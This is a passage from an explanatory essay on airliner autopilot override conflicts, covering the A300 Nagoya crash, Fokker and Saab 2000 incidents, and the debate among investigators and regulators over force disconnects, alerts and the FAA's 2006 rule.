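The NTSB described three steep climbs at Moscow instead of four, and attributed the disconnection to the aircraft climbing above 1,500 feet, whereas the German account attributes it to the change of mode. The aircraft passed that height and changed mode at almost the same moment, so the height alone cannot show which explanation is right. But the German account agrees with Airbus's description of the A310's force disconnect, which depended on the mode. The NTSB had also heard of a similar event on an Eastern Airlines A300 approaching Atlanta in 1987, which it was still trying to confirm in August 1994.

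All three crews were wrong about whether the autopilot was engaged. The 1985 crew thought it was off when it was on, which explains why they kept pushing. The crews at Helsinki and Moscow thought it was still on after it had disengaged. That may have delayed their recovery, because a pilot who believes the autopilot is still controlling the stabiliser has less reason to try the trim switch.

### A force disconnect that left out go-around mode

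Airbus responded to the 1985 incident with Mod. 7187, which disengaged the autopilot when a pilot applied a force of 15 kilograms to the column, except in go-around mode and in the last 400 feet of an automatic landing. The DGAC approved the modification on 18 March 1988.

This would have ended the 1985 conflict early, because that crew was pushing against an autopilot in altitude-hold mode. It did not help when the autopilot was in go-around mode, as at Nagoya, where the aircraft was built with Mod. 7187.

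Airbus also did little to explain the change. In June 1989 it issued a service bulletin, a notice to airlines about an inspection or modification, that incorporated Mod. 7187 but did not mention it. In January 1991, after Helsinki and a month before the Moscow incident, it added a caution to the crew manual about overriding the autopilot in land and go-around modes.

Service Bulletin A300-22-6021 extended the autopilot disconnect at 15 kilograms of force to go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus issued it on 24 June 1993, more than four years after the Helsinki incident. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission considered both this delay and the earlier one too long, given how serious the incidents were.

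Below 400 feet, a pilot could still push against the autopilot without disconnecting it. Airbus argued that only slight inputs would be needed at that height, and that the control forces should not become very high before landing. The NTSB disagreed because it thought the stabiliser would still have time to reach its limit. The Nagoya data support that concern, because autotrim took about 18 seconds to reach full nose-up, while an aircraft on a three-degree glide path at 140 knots takes about 32 seconds to descend from 400 feet. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission said that a crew could also begin a go-around from very low height, push to limit the pitch and have a mistrimmed aircraft before reaching 400 feet.

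The bulletin applied to the A300-600 family, and Airbus issued a similar one for the A310. Neither covered the A300B4-203FF, the older model involved in the near-stall at Helsinki. According to the NTSB, Airbus thought older A300s differed enough in performance and autopilot design not to need the change.

### Why China Airlines was waiting for its computers to fail

Airbus rated the bulletin "Recommended", the second of four categories. Airlines usually carry out a "Mandatory" bulletin as soon as they can and fit the others around their maintenance schedules.

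China Airlines received the bulletin on 29 July 1993 and decided to adopt it. The modification changed the software in each aircraft's two flight control computers. The airline lacked the equipment to do this, so it had to send the computers to Singapore, where their manufacturer, Sextant Avionique, had a workshop. Because the bulletin was only "Recommended", China Airlines judged it not urgent and planned to have each computer modified the next time it needed repair.

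China Airlines had six aircraft of this type, with twelve computers in service and six spares. It had sent four computers for repair in 1991 and eight in 1992. At that average of six a year, modifying all eighteen during repairs would have taken about three years, even if no computer failed twice. It sent none for repair between the date of the bulletin and the crash. The Singapore workshop began doing the modification only in December 1993, so a computer sent for repair before then might not have been modified.

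When Taiwan's authorities ordered the airline to make the change promptly, on 3 May 1994, it finished the job in about four months.

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought the "Recommended" rating had considerably influenced the airline's decision, as had Airbus's failure to explain clearly why the modification was needed. Airbus had sent airlines summaries of the three incidents, but without enough technical background to show what the incidents had in common. China Airlines trained some pilots using a technical report on the Moscow incident, but neither of the Nagoya pilots attended because they were not yet flying the A300-600R.

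After the crash, regulators made the modification compulsory. In August 1994 the DGAC and the Japanese authorities each gave operators 24 months. Japan's order included the A300B4-203FF. The FAA gave operators of the A310 and A300-600 only 60 days from 2 November. Airbus changed the bulletin's rating to "Mandatory" on 13 December.

The NTSB had asked for a force disconnect that worked at any altitude and in any mode. The FAA issued further directives up to 1998, according to the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the serious incident to Saab 2000, G-LGNO* (2016). By 2016 every A300 and A310 in service had a force disconnect.

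### The Fokker 70 and 100

By July 2006 the Dutch aviation authority knew of at least ten events in which crews of Fokker's small jets, the 70 and 100, had overpowered the autopilot without disengaging it. Most happened when the workload was high and the pilot needed to take manual control at once.

In a case described by the AAIB, both pilots mistook the autopilot's resistance for an elevator jam that had already cleared. On 3 November 2000 a Fokker 100 was approaching Paris when its elevator jammed, probably because of ice. The co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, and the captain partly freed the column by force. At about this time the autopilot engaged again, though neither pilot remembered switching it on. The ice then cleared without the crew realising it, and they were now pushing against an autopilot that was trimming nose-up. The captain had the cabin crew move passengers to the front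 to help bring the nose down, but even then he needed almost full forward column.

He tried the trim switches several times, but they had no effect while the autopilot was engaged, as on the A300 in go-around mode. Finally he moved the manual trim wheel, which disengaged the autopilot, and regained full control.

The Dutch authority required a modification that disengaged the autopilot when a pilot held the trim switches for more than 1.5 seconds. It expected that a pilot who felt heavy control forces would try to trim them away, as the captain near Paris had done. By April 2015 Fokker had received no more reports of crews overpowering the autopilot.

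### The Saab 2000 near Sumburgh

On the evening of 15 December 2014, a Loganair Saab 2000 twin turboprop was approaching Sumburgh in the Shetland Islands with 30 passengers and three crew. Thunderstorms were forecast, and the commander had briefed the co-pilot on what to do if lightning struck: turn up the cockpit lights, know where the torches were and remember the emergency elevator trim switch. About nine nautical miles out, the commander broke off the approach because the weather radar showed a storm just beyond the airport. The autopilot turned the aircraft south and held it at 2,000 feet.

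At 19:10:20 lightning struck the nose and left through the tail. The commander broke off a radio call, told the co-pilot that he had control and began to pull back on the column. He also pressed the trim switches to raise the nose.

The flight data recorder shows that the autopilot stayed engaged for another two minutes and 46 seconds, but both pilots later recalled that it had disconnected immediately, with its usual warning tone. The cockpit voice recorder held only 30 minutes and had recorded over the event, so the evidence for what the pilots believed comes from their interviews. They also misremembered the flight path. Neither recalled climbing above 2,000 feet, and both thought the aircraft had started to descend straight after the strike.

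The commander had good reason to expect the autopilot to disconnect. He had only 143 hours on the Saab 2000 but 4,640 on the smaller Saab 340. In his Saab 340 simulator training, a lightning strike had knocked out both generators and disconnected the autopilot. He also told investigators that using the trim switches would disconnect the autopilot, which was true on the Saab 340 but not on the Saab 2000. If he believed this during the flight, pressing the switches would have made him more confident that the autopilot was off.

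The autopilot's target was still 2,000 feet. When the commander pulled the aircraft above that, the autopilot trimmed nose-down to bring it back. The pilots pulled harder, and over the next two and a half minutes the aircraft climbed in steps to 4,000 feet, with two short descents. The co-pilot sent a distress call and joined in on the controls. Mistrim cautions appeared on the displays, but neither pilot acted on them. The commander asked for the emergency trim switch, which had no effect because it worked only after the system had detected certain failures, and nothing had failed.

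By 4,000 feet the pilots were pulling with more than 80 pounds of force and the column was almost fully back.

### Why pulling fully back was not enough

The Saab 2000's stabiliser is fixed, so the conflict was over the elevator alone. The elevator moves by roughly the sum of the electrical commands from the column and the pitch trim. The trim can move the elevator without moving the column, so the column's position does not show the pilot where the elevator is.

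The column's share shrinks as the aircraft speeds up. At low speed, each degree of column movement commands two degrees of elevator. At 274 knots and above, it commands only 0.53. The maximum deflection available from the trim does not shrink. At 270 knots, the most that the column could add was 6.4° nose-up, while full nose-down trim commanded 10° the other way. With nose-up elevator positive, as in the first section, the total is

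E = 6.4 − 10 = −3.6

If the trim were fully nose-down at that speed, a pilot holding the column fully back would still have 3.6° of nose-down elevator. The trim actually stopped at just under 9°, which was enough.

The aircraft stayed near 4,000 feet for about ten seconds. Then the nose dropped and the speed increased, which made the column less effective when it was already close to its limit. The crew reduced power almost to idle, but the descent steepened.

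The autopilot disengaged at 19:13:06, as the aircraft passed 3,600 feet with its nose 10° down. Data from one of the two air data computers, which supply airspeed and altitude, had been invalid or missing for about a tenth of a second, and the autopilot was designed to disengage when that happened. The fault was unrelated to the pilots' efforts. Without it, the autopilot would have disengaged slightly later in the dive, when the nose reached 17° down.

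The trim was still about 90% nose-down, but the pilots used their trim switches, which now worked, and held the column fully back. The nose reached 19° down before it began to rise. The descent rate peaked at 9,500 feet per minute at a height of 1,600 feet, and the speed reached 330 knots, 80 knots over the limit. The lowest recorded height was about 1,100 feet above the sea, which would have been seven seconds from impact at the peak descent rate.

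The commander still thought the elevator control was faulty. He pulled a handle that separates the two pilots' columns, in case one had jammed, and flew back to Aberdeen, where he landed safely. Inspectors found minor lightning damage to the nose and tail, but no fault in the elevator controls or the autopilot.

The AAIB concluded that a force disconnect set at about 25 pounds would have disengaged the autopilot about 20 seconds after the lightning strike, when the aircraft was at 2,200 feet. Trim switches that disengaged the autopilot would also have ended the conflict early, if the commander was pressing them when he said he was. If the autopilot had stayed engaged but had not trimmed against him, he would have had to hold an extra 25 pounds of force but would have had enough elevator to keep control.

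### What 22 airliner types do when a pilot pushes

The AAIB compared the autopilots of 22 airliner types to see whether any others shared three features of the Saab's:

- A pilot can overpower the autopilot and move the elevator without disengaging it.
- The autopilot can trim in the opposite direction.
- The main pitch trim switches have no effect and do not disengage the autopilot.

The original A300 and A310 and the Fokker 70 and 100 had combined all three in some modes. Only the Saab 2000 still did. The AAIB warned that it had not surveyed every airliner in service, so there may have been others.

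Most newer designs keep the autopilot from trimming against a pilot who overrides it by using a force disconnect, which switches the autopilot off when the pilot pushes or pulls hard enough on the controls. All of Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners have one, as do the Boeing 777 and 787. ATR added one to its turboprops in 1993, after crews had overridden the autopilot on approach and its trimming had increased the forces on the column.

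Boeing's older aircraft worked differently. On a 757, 767 or 747 with one autopilot engaged, the pilot could overpower the autopilot, which could not trim the opposite way. Using the trim switches would disengage it. On older 737s, enough force on the controls switched the autopilot to control wheel steering, a mode in which it follows the pilot's movements of the control wheel. Crews did not always recognise this change, so from January 2015 Boeing built new 737s with autopilots that disengaged under force.

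On the Saab 340, the modified Fokkers and the Embraer 120, the autopilot stays engaged when a pilot pushes against it and may trim the other way. The trim switches disengage it, which protects the crew only if the pilot tries to trim. The first officer at Nagoya, the captain near Paris and, by his own account, the Saab commander all tried to. But the AAIB cited other incidents in which pilots under stress had not used the trim when they felt high forces. It therefore preferred an autopilot that disconnects when the pilot applies enough force to the controls.

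The FAA had run a similar survey before it tightened its autopilot rules in 2006. In every aircraft it examined that lacked a force disconnect, either the trim switches disengaged the autopilot or a cut-out stopped it from trimming against the pilot. The survey did not include the Saab 2000 or the Fokkers, which had none of these protections. The 2006 rule says that overriding an autopilot must not create a potential hazard, but it applied only to new designs. In 2016 the AAIB asked for changes to the Saab, but the European regulator considered a force disconnect disproportionate, according to the AAIB's record of its reply.

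Pressing the disconnect button would have stopped the autopilot in all six flights below. Nagoya is the only one in which a pilot is known to have ended the conflict that way, and by then it was too late to prevent the mistrim. These cases cannot show how often crews press the button in time, because conflicts that end early are seldom investigated.

| Aircraft | Crew's goal | Automation's goal | Surface fought over | What ended the conflict |
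|---|---|---|---|---|
| A300-600, 1985 | Continue descending | Hold 4,200 feet | Pilot's elevator against autopilot's stabiliser | The autopilot changed mode and trimmed nose-down; the captain's trim input then disengaged it |
| A300B4, Helsinki, 1989 | Continue the approach without a sudden climb | Go around | Pilot's elevator against autopilot's stabiliser | The autopilot disengaged, through the captain's action or for an unknown reason; the mistrim remained |
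| A310, Moscow, 1991 | Go around less steeply | Go around at its commanded pitch | Pilot's elevator against autopilot's stabiliser | The pilot's push disengaged the autopilot after a mode change; the mistrim remained |
| A300-600R, Nagoya, 1994 | Return to the glide path and land | Go around | Pilot's elevator against autopilot's stabiliser | The first officer disengaged the autopilots; the mistrim remained |
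| Fokker 100, near Paris, 2000 | Stop the nose rising | Follow the engaged autopilot mode, trimming nose-up | Pilot's elevator against autopilot's stabiliser | The captain moved the manual trim wheel, which disengaged the autopilot |
| Saab 2000, near Sumburgh, 2014 | Climb | Return to 2,000 feet | Elevator, through the column and the trim | An unrelated data fault disengaged the autopilot; the pilots then trimmed nose-up |

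## The view that the pilot's force on the controls should always win

In most of the flights just compared, the pilots pushed or pulled against an autopilot that stayed engaged. Some accident investigators think that in any airliner, a pilot who moves the controls firmly enough should gain control of the aircraft, whatever its height or active autopilot mode. Pilots' unions make a closely related demand, that pilots have final authority over the flight path.

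### The argument from responsibility

The philosophy behind this view comes from Charles Billings's *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991). Billings, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, was responding to US airlines' complaint that the industry had no scientifically based way to divide tasks between pilots and machines. He used "human-centred automation" to mean automation that works cooperatively with people towards stated objectives, as a tool that they direct.

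His main principles form a chain:

1. The pilot in command bears the ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight.
2. Nobody can be responsible for something without having authority over it.
3. The pilot must therefore be in command.
4. To command, the pilot must be involved, either by flying the aircraft or by managing the people and machines that fly it.
5. To be involved, the pilot must be informed about the state and progress of the flight.
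6. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, because it can fail, and monitoring works only if the automation normally behaves predictably.

The argument from the pilot's responsibility depends on the premise that responsibility requires authority. In 1991 Billings treated this premise as axiomatic, noting that American regulations give captains "essentially unlimited authority" to fulfil their responsibility. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, in *Human-centred automation for ATM*, recalls Billings saying in a conversation about air traffic controllers that you cannot "hold someone responsible for something over which they don't have full authority".

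One could agree that authority should go with responsibility and still deny that the pilot's force should always win. If an autopilot could refuse a pilot's command, its manufacturer could be held responsible for the results. After the Nagoya crash, however, the court ordered the crew's employer to pay compensation and cleared Airbus. One judgment doesn't establish a general rule, but it shows that a crew's employer can be held liable for a conflict that the aircraft's design helped to cause.

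Billings also argued on practical grounds that pilots should stay in command, because people can cope with failures that no designer foresaw. He cited the engine failure on a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989. He thought computers could respond to new situations only in narrow, well-understood domains. Better computers would weaken this argument, but not the argument from responsibility.

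Billings accepted that pilots make mistakes, and he wanted automation to monitor them. He had in mind systems such as ground proximity warning systems, which alert a crew to rising terrain but leave the avoiding manoeuvre to the pilot. He credited them with a sharp fall in accidents in which crews flew sound aircraft into the ground.

In his 1997 book on aviation automation, Billings traced the main problems to complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity. The A300's go-around mode had most of these faults. The stabiliser moved silently and without a command from the pilot. The autopilot was also unpredictable in his sense, because a firm push disconnected it in cruise but not in go-around mode.

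### From command to the control column

None of these principles refers to force. Every pilot in the flights described so far had a disconnect button on the control wheel, and one could argue that a pilot with a working button is already in command. The argument for a force disconnect therefore also needs the premise that pilots under stress take over by moving the controls and may not press the button first.

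The AAIB argued for this premise in its report on the Saab 2000. It thought the designers had probably expected pilots to almost always press the button before touching the controls. If a pilot forgot, the extra force on the column should have been a clue that the autopilot was still engaged, followed by the mistrim cautions. None of these worked near Sumburgh. The AAIB concluded that the commander's first pull on the column appeared to be instinctive.

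Taking the controls may not have been quite "instinctive". The commander expected lightning to disconnect the autopilot, and if he thought it had, he made a sensible decision based on a false belief. Either way, the designer has to allow for a pilot who doesn't press the disconnect button, because a pilot who believes the autopilot is off has no reason to press it.

On a Cessna Citation flight to Edinburgh in March 2008, the lights that showed the autopilot was engaged went out, probably because a circuit breaker had tripped, so the commander thought the autopilot was off. He tried the controls and found them "unresponsive and very stiff". He was almost certainly feeling the autopilot's servo. Convinced that he would lose control at a normal approach speed, he touched down at 193 knots and stopped 50 metres from the end of the runway.

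The AAIB also used a Boeing 737 incident at Bournemouth in September 2007 to show that pilots push before they trim. The autothrottle had disengaged without the crew noticing, and the autopilot had trimmed the stabiliser well nose-up as the aircraft slowed. The autopilot disengaged during the go-around, and full thrust then raised the nose. The commander held the column fully forward for 30 seconds, and the co-pilot pushed too, but neither used the trim switches during that time. The aircraft pitched up to 44° and stalled. The crew first used the trim 50 seconds after first pushing the column fully forward, and they recovered the aircraft.

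These cases give a reason to prefer a force disconnect to one that relies on the trim switches, because pushing or pulling on the controls was the only thing all the crews did. The AAIB asked the American and European regulators to accept only autopilots that disengage under a significant force and do not trim against the crew.

### What the investigators wanted Airbus to change

The engineering case is older than the Saab incident. Four months after Nagoya, the NTSB compared the A300 and A310 with airliners built by Boeing and Douglas. It found that Boeing and Douglas autopilots disconnected in several ways, for example:

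- when the pilot's and the autopilot's elevator commands differed;
- when the pilot applied enough force to the column in pitch or roll;
- when the pilot used the trim switch or trimmed the stabiliser by hand.

Some of these aircraft also had cut-out switches, which stopped the electric trim when the pilot moved the column far enough against it. Many had a warning horn or some other sign that the stabiliser was moving, and some prevented the autopilot from trimming nose-up during a go-around. The NTSB said the disconnections and warnings worked at every height, even in land and go-around modes.

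This contrast was slightly oversimplified. The AAIB's later survey found that on the Boeing 747, 757 and 767, force on the column disconnected the autopilots only when more than one was engaged, as on an automatic approach. Both autopilots were engaged at Nagoya, and the captain had previously flown 747s. If those 747s behaved as the survey describes, the push he ordered would probably have disconnected their autopilots.

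The NTSB drew on a general rule that one failure, omission or slow reaction should not cause the loss of an aircraft. It made three recommendations to the FAA about the A300 and A310:

| Recommendation | What the NTSB wanted |
|---|---|
| A-94-164 | Immediate and recurrent training on the danger of pushing or pulling against the autopilot in land or go-around mode |
| A-94-165 | An autopilot that disconnects when the pilot makes a specified input to the controls or trim, at any height and in any mode |
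| A-94-166 | An alert that pilots will notice whenever the stabiliser moves, whatever is moving it |

France's accident investigator, the BEA, had already asked the French civil aviation authority, the DGAC, in June 1994 to require a modification that would disconnect the autopilot when a pilot overrode it in land or go-around mode.

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), made a similar request but left more room for different designs. It wanted crews to be able to control the aircraft safely at any height by applying more than a certain force to the controls. It asked Airbus to review the disconnect and override functions, and to consider preventing autotrim from causing a mistrim during a prolonged override. An autopilot that yielded to the pilot and stopped trimming might satisfy these requests without disconnecting.

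The commission also noticed that override and disconnect functions differed between manufacturers, and it proposed that Japan press for common specifications. Pilots who change aircraft types can rely on pushing the controls to make the autopilot release control only if this works in every aircraft they fly.

### Nagoya with a 15-kilogram disconnect

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the mistrim would have been prevented by the modification China Airlines had not yet installed, which had a threshold of 15 kilograms (147 newtons, or 33 pounds). The NTSB thought it "probable" that a disconnect would have prevented the accident, but also that an alert that the stabiliser was moving would have done so. Its letter gave no figure for how hard the first officer had pushed.

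The elevator kept moving nose-down, so we can infer that the first officer was overpowering the autopilots. That took about 20 kilograms of force, a third more than the threshold.

The timing also supports this view. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found that the elevator was 3.5° nose-down when the autopilots engaged, returned to between 2.8° and 2.4° over the next two seconds, and then moved further down again. The autopilots were probably pushing back during those two seconds, before the first officer overcame them. If so, a disconnect triggered by the pilot's force would have occurred by about 11:14:21, when the stabiliser had barely moved.

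Even an autopilot disconnection at 11:14:25 would have been early enough. At the two-to-one ratio assumed earlier, the first officer would have needed 2.8° of nose-down elevator to balance the stabiliser's 1.4° of movement. That would have left him about 12° in reserve, instead of the 1° that remained once the stabiliser reached its limit.

The modification did not work below 400 feet, but this would have made no difference at Nagoya. The aircraft was about 900 feet above the ground when the autopilots engaged and about 560 feet above it when the first officer switched them off.

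It is less certain what the crew would have done next. They would have been above the glide path, with go-around mode still on the display. One of them had just engaged the autopilots and might have re-engaged them. But the first officer's next push would have disconnected them before autotrim had time to move the stabiliser far. The disconnect warning would also have alerted the captain, who may not have known that the autopilots were on. The crew might still have made a poor approach, but the sequence that led to the stall needed a large mistrim.

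The A310 at Moscow shows why the pilot's force on the controls has to disconnect the autopilot in every mode. Its autopilot disconnected under force only after leaving go-around mode, and by then the stabiliser was far out of trim.

### The Saab with a 25-pound disconnect

The AAIB concluded that a disconnect set at about 25 pounds (111 newtons) would have prevented the Saab's loss of control. It based this conclusion on a force it had calculated using data from the manufacturer, because the flight recorder stored the column's position but not the force on it.

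The calculation is simple enough to check. Moving the column from neutral took about 2 pounds, and the force then rose steadily to a maximum of 65 pounds at full travel. Overpowering the autopilot's servo added about 24 pounds. A pilot therefore needed about

2 + 24 = 26 pounds

to start moving the column against the autopilot, and about

65 + 24 = 89 pounds

to hold it at full travel. This fits the AAIB's figure of more than 80 pounds with the column almost fully back.

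A 25-pound threshold is so close to the 26 pounds needed to move the column that a small error in either figure could change when the autopilot disconnected, but it would hardly change the outcome. Even with a 50-pound threshold, the autopilot would have disconnected with the column about two-fifths of the way back, and the pilots pulled well past that point during the climb.

The AAIB also had to assume that the commander could have flown the aircraft once it responded normally. Saab disagreed, saying that such a disoriented crew, making contradictory inputs, might have fared worse if the autopilot had disconnected. Neither pilot remembered the climb, which is some evidence of disorientation.

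But the autopilot may have added to that confusion. The AAIB found that the aircraft's two brief descents during the climb both happened when the pilots relaxed their pull and the nose-down trim lowered the nose. To the pilots, the aircraft would have seemed prone to descend. With the autopilot off and no opposing trim, they would have had less reason to keep pulling harder. After the autopilot did disengage, they also recovered from a steep dive with the trim still almost fully nose-down, which suggests that they could have managed a nearly trimmed aircraft at 2,200 feet.

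The AAIB thought that stopping the opposing trim would also have been enough, even with the autopilot still engaged. So the Saab case is stronger evidence for making the autopilot yield to the pilot than for disconnecting it in particular. Both remedies had drawbacks. SHK (2016), Sweden's accident investigator, called compulsory modification of a whole fleet "a very invasive measure".

### What the pilots' federation asks for

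*Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025), from the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), covers any system that can move the control surfaces or change thrust. IFALPA wants pilots to have "full and sole authority" to choose the level of automation. It also wants them to be able to undo an automatic change at once if they judge this necessary for safety, and to disengage a malfunctioning system completely. In its view, taking control should require "no exceptional skill, alertness, or strength".

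The 2025 paper calls for disengagement that is simple, intuitive and "available through a dedicated procedure". That could describe a button, and the paper does not call for a force disconnect. But the Saab would have trouble meeting the standard on strength and alertness, because its pilots had to pull very hard, and to press the right button they first had to realise, under stress, that the autopilot was still on.

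IFALPA's position also applies when pilots are flying by hand. It would let them override some of the protections that manufacturers build into the flight controls.

IFALPA's 2026 paper on loss of control in flight (LOC-I), *LOC-I and Aircraft Trim Systems*, reports that in most trim-related events the aircraft reached its worst mistrim in less than a minute, often without the crew recognising it. It also says that in numerous accidents and incidents, crews never tried the trim switches or tried them only after a minute or two. IFALPA gives no count or list of cases, but the 737 crew at Bournemouth fits the description.

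IFALPA therefore wants crews to be able to override automatic trim by hand, and to have clear alerts and training in recovering from a mistrim. The case for letting the pilot's force win is incomplete without these measures, because a pilot who gains control of the elevator after the stabiliser has moved may still lose control of the aircraft, as happened at Bournemouth.

### When the pilot is confused

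A force sensor shows how hard a pilot is pushing, but not why. The pilot may have decided to take over, or may be pushing because the aircraft is doing something they don't understand.

A force disconnect would have left some of the pilots in these conflicts flying by hand when they had clearly not decided to. The pilot at Moscow wanted the go-around that the autopilot was flying, but less steep. At Nagoya, whoever engaged the autopilots probably wanted their help to get back to the glide path.

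It would also have given them an aircraft close to trim, which is the best reply to the objection. Disconnection is useful even if the pilot has misunderstood the automation, because it leaves one controller instead of two. At Nagoya, either the first officer or the autopilots could probably have flown a safe path alone. Disconnection also makes the aircraft respond normally to the pilot's inputs again. While autotrim was cancelling the first officer's push, the aircraft's response gave him misleading evidence about whether pushing worked.

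That reply shows why one side should yield, but not why it should be the autopilot. An aircraft could instead lock the pilot out until someone pressed the disconnect button. In a 2004 proposal quoted by the AAIB, the FAA rejected a ban on overriding the autopilot because force on the controls might be a crew's last resort after a failure or in an emergency manoeuvre. A lock-out would also fail a pilot who, like the Saab commander, believes the autopilot is already off.

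Confusion remains a serious problem because a force disconnect also gives control to a pilot who is pushing the wrong way. The disconnection can also be dangerous if it comes as a surprise. For example, the NTSB investigated two upsets on the MD-11 airliner that followed manual inputs with the autopilot engaged. A force threshold can keep an accidental knock from disconnecting the autopilot, but a confused pilot may push as hard as one who knows what is wrong.

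## The view that an alert and a procedure can be enough

An alternative to a force disconnect is to leave the autopilot engaged, warn the crew that a mistrim is building up and give them a procedure for removing it: grip the controls firmly, disconnect the autopilot by hand and retrim. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts this as one way to make an autopilot safe to override, and the FAA has accepted it too. *SAAB 2000, G-LGNO* (AAIB, 2024) records the AAIB's attempts since 2016 to change both regulators' minds.

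An alert is attractive because pilots who fight the autopilot often don't know it is on. A good warning would correct that mistake before they had to fly by hand. A force disconnect also sounds a warning, but only after the autopilot has disengaged.

The Nagoya crash is consistent with this view, because nothing directly alerted the crew to the mistrim and their manual was unclear about overriding the autopilot. The NTSB thought an alert that the stabiliser was moving would probably have prevented the crash. The Saab incident near Sumburgh is harder to reconcile with this view, because the displays showed mistrim cautions and the pilots did not act on them.

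### Override as a safeguard

Airbus had presented override on the A300 as protection against a malfunction, and disconnection as the proper response. On this reasoning, a pilot overpowers a malfunctioning autopilot only until they can press the disconnect button.

The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2004), the proposal that led to the current American rule, likewise treated override as a possible last resort. It also required manufacturers to assess what would happen if the autopilot failed to disengage when the pilot pressed the button. A pilot who cannot switch the autopilot off needs to be able to overpower it. If a manufacturer claimed that the crew could still land by hand with the autopilot engaged, the FAA expected a flight test to demonstrate it.

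But this argument doesn't justify letting autotrim keep working against the pilot. If the autopilot has malfunctioned, opposing trim makes it harder to overpower the longer the pilot pushes. Overpowering it is then a safeguard only for a short push, and the crew needs an alert or a procedure to keep it short.

### A handling error or a design fault

Dassault Aviation, the French manufacturer of business jets, supported reasonable protection against override in its comments on the 2004 proposal. But it emphasised that the pilot in command has the primary responsibility for operating the autopilot properly, and can fulfil it only by knowing the aircraft's systems and following the right procedures. Billings had drawn a different conclusion from the same responsibility, that pilots must have authority over the automation.

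In its final rule, *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), the FAA agreed that existing autopilots were safe and had flown for millions of hours. But it replied that several accidents and incidents in the previous 15 years had begun with a pilot overriding the autopilot. Pilots did not always disconnect it first, whatever their training, and the FAA wanted the result of an override to be safe anyway.

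SHK (2016), the Swedish accident investigator, made an argument about the Saab 2000 similar to Dassault's. SHK represented the country that designed the aircraft, so it could comment on the AAIB's draft report, and the AAIB printed its comments as an appendix. SHK pointed out that the Saab was properly certified and had behaved as designed. It added that the commander had departed from standard procedures although nothing was urgent, which may have added to the co-pilot's stress. The aircraft had also given many visual and audible warnings that the autopilot was still engaged, including a master caution, but the crew had either not noticed them or not understood them.

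SHK therefore blamed the crew's understanding and handling of the aircraft, and saw training as the remedy. The airline had already improved its training, so SHK saw no need for further recommendations. Forcing autopilot changes on a whole fleet would require "particularly serious concerns" about safety, and SHK did not think one crew's error justified it.

SHK has a point about training, which could have corrected the commander's belief that lightning would disconnect the autopilot. But the warnings SHK lists weaken the case for relying on warnings, because the more of them the aircraft gave, the less reason there is to think that another would have helped.

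EASA shared some of SHK's concern about proportion. In February 2017 it told the AAIB that some simple improvements to the Saab deserved further study, but that adding a force disconnect would be disproportionate. Later that year the FAA said that a force disconnect might not be feasible on older aircraft or on new versions of them. An older autopilot may have no sensor to measure the force the pilot applies to the controls.

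### How Nagoya changed the rule

The two sides disagree about how to comply with one paragraph of section 25.1329 of the American airworthiness rules, whose European counterpart is CS 25.1329. Before 2006, the American section required that pilots be able to disengage the autopilot "quickly and positively" and that each control wheel have a quick-release control for doing so. The autopilot also had to avoid hazardous deviations in the flight path, assuming that the pilot began to correct them within a reasonable time. The section did not mention override, and its official guidance dated from 1968.

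Nagoya was the main reason the FAA set up a Human Factors Team, which reported in June 1996. The FAA (1997) then asked a working group of experts to revise the rules on flight guidance. The FAA published its proposal in August 2004 and the final rule in April 2006, twelve years after the crash. EASA's *NPA No 18-2006* (2006), the matching European proposal, also cited Nagoya.

The final rule mistakenly attributes NTSB recommendation A-92-035 to the 1994 Nagoya crash, although the recommendation's number dates it to 1992. The rule's list of the NTSB recommendations it addresses also omits A-94-165, in which the NTSB called after Nagoya for an autopilot disconnect that worked in every mode.

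Under paragraph (l) of the new rule, the autopilot must not "create a potential hazard" when the crew applies an override force to the controls, but it doesn't have to disengage, stop trimming or sound an alert.

### What counts as a potential hazard

The working group had written "unsafe condition", but the FAA changed this to "potential hazard" because it already used the first phrase as the legal test for issuing airworthiness directives, its compulsory orders to fix aircraft in service. The FAA declined to define "potential hazard" completely because it could not foresee every future design. Broadly, the term covers anything that could significantly reduce safety margins or undermine an assumption in the manufacturer's safety assessment.

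A potential hazard can exist even while the aircraft is flying smoothly. The FAA had in mind what would happen if, during the override, the autopilot disengaged, the pilot suddenly let go or something else failed. The level-flight example in the first section is the kind of potential hazard that paragraph (l) forbids, because the aircraft stays level only until the pilot lets go.

The FAA rule also limits the jolt, or transient, when an override makes the autopilot disengage. Under normal conditions it allows only a minor transient, which might cause passengers some physical discomfort or give the crew slightly more work. In failures or severe weather it allows a significant transient, which may cause non-fatal injuries, provided the crew can recover without exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

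A member of the working group objected to calling an override normal, because manufacturers might conclude that it was an ordinary way to disengage an autopilot. The FAA replied that an override was normal, though not the preferred method. If the FAA had classed it as abnormal, the rule would have permitted a larger jolt.

In July 1996, the captain of an American Airlines MD-11 became concerned that the autopilot would not level off at the assigned altitude. He pulled back on the column and then disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft immediately pitched up, reaching 2.3 times gravity, and four people were injured. Disconnecting the autopilot was the correct way to end the conflict, but doing so while pulling on the column caused a jolt. When a procedure ends with disconnecting the autopilot, the alert therefore has to prepare the pilot for the disconnection as well as prompt it.

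The rule applies only to new designs and to some major changes to existing ones. Adding an automatic landing system to an aircraft that never had one would count as a major change, but replacing an old analogue autopilot with a digital one normally would not. Even for a major change, a manufacturer can avoid the new requirements by showing that compliance would be impractical, for instance because the cost would outweigh the safety benefit. The FAA estimated that the rule would justify its cost if it averted seven accidents in 34 years.

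### With and without automatic disengagement

The FAA explains how to comply in an advisory circular, which describes one acceptable method without making it compulsory. It issued a version for the new rule in July 2006 and replaced it in October 2014 with the one numbered 25.1329-1C. A revision in 2016 left the advice on override alone. The FAA gave separate advice for autopilots that disengage under force and those that do not:

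| | Autopilot disengages under force | Autopilot stays engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Force that disengages it | Enough to show that the pilot means to overpower it | None |
| Trim during a sustained push | Should not oppose the pilot in a way that would cause unacceptable motion on disengagement | Not mentioned |
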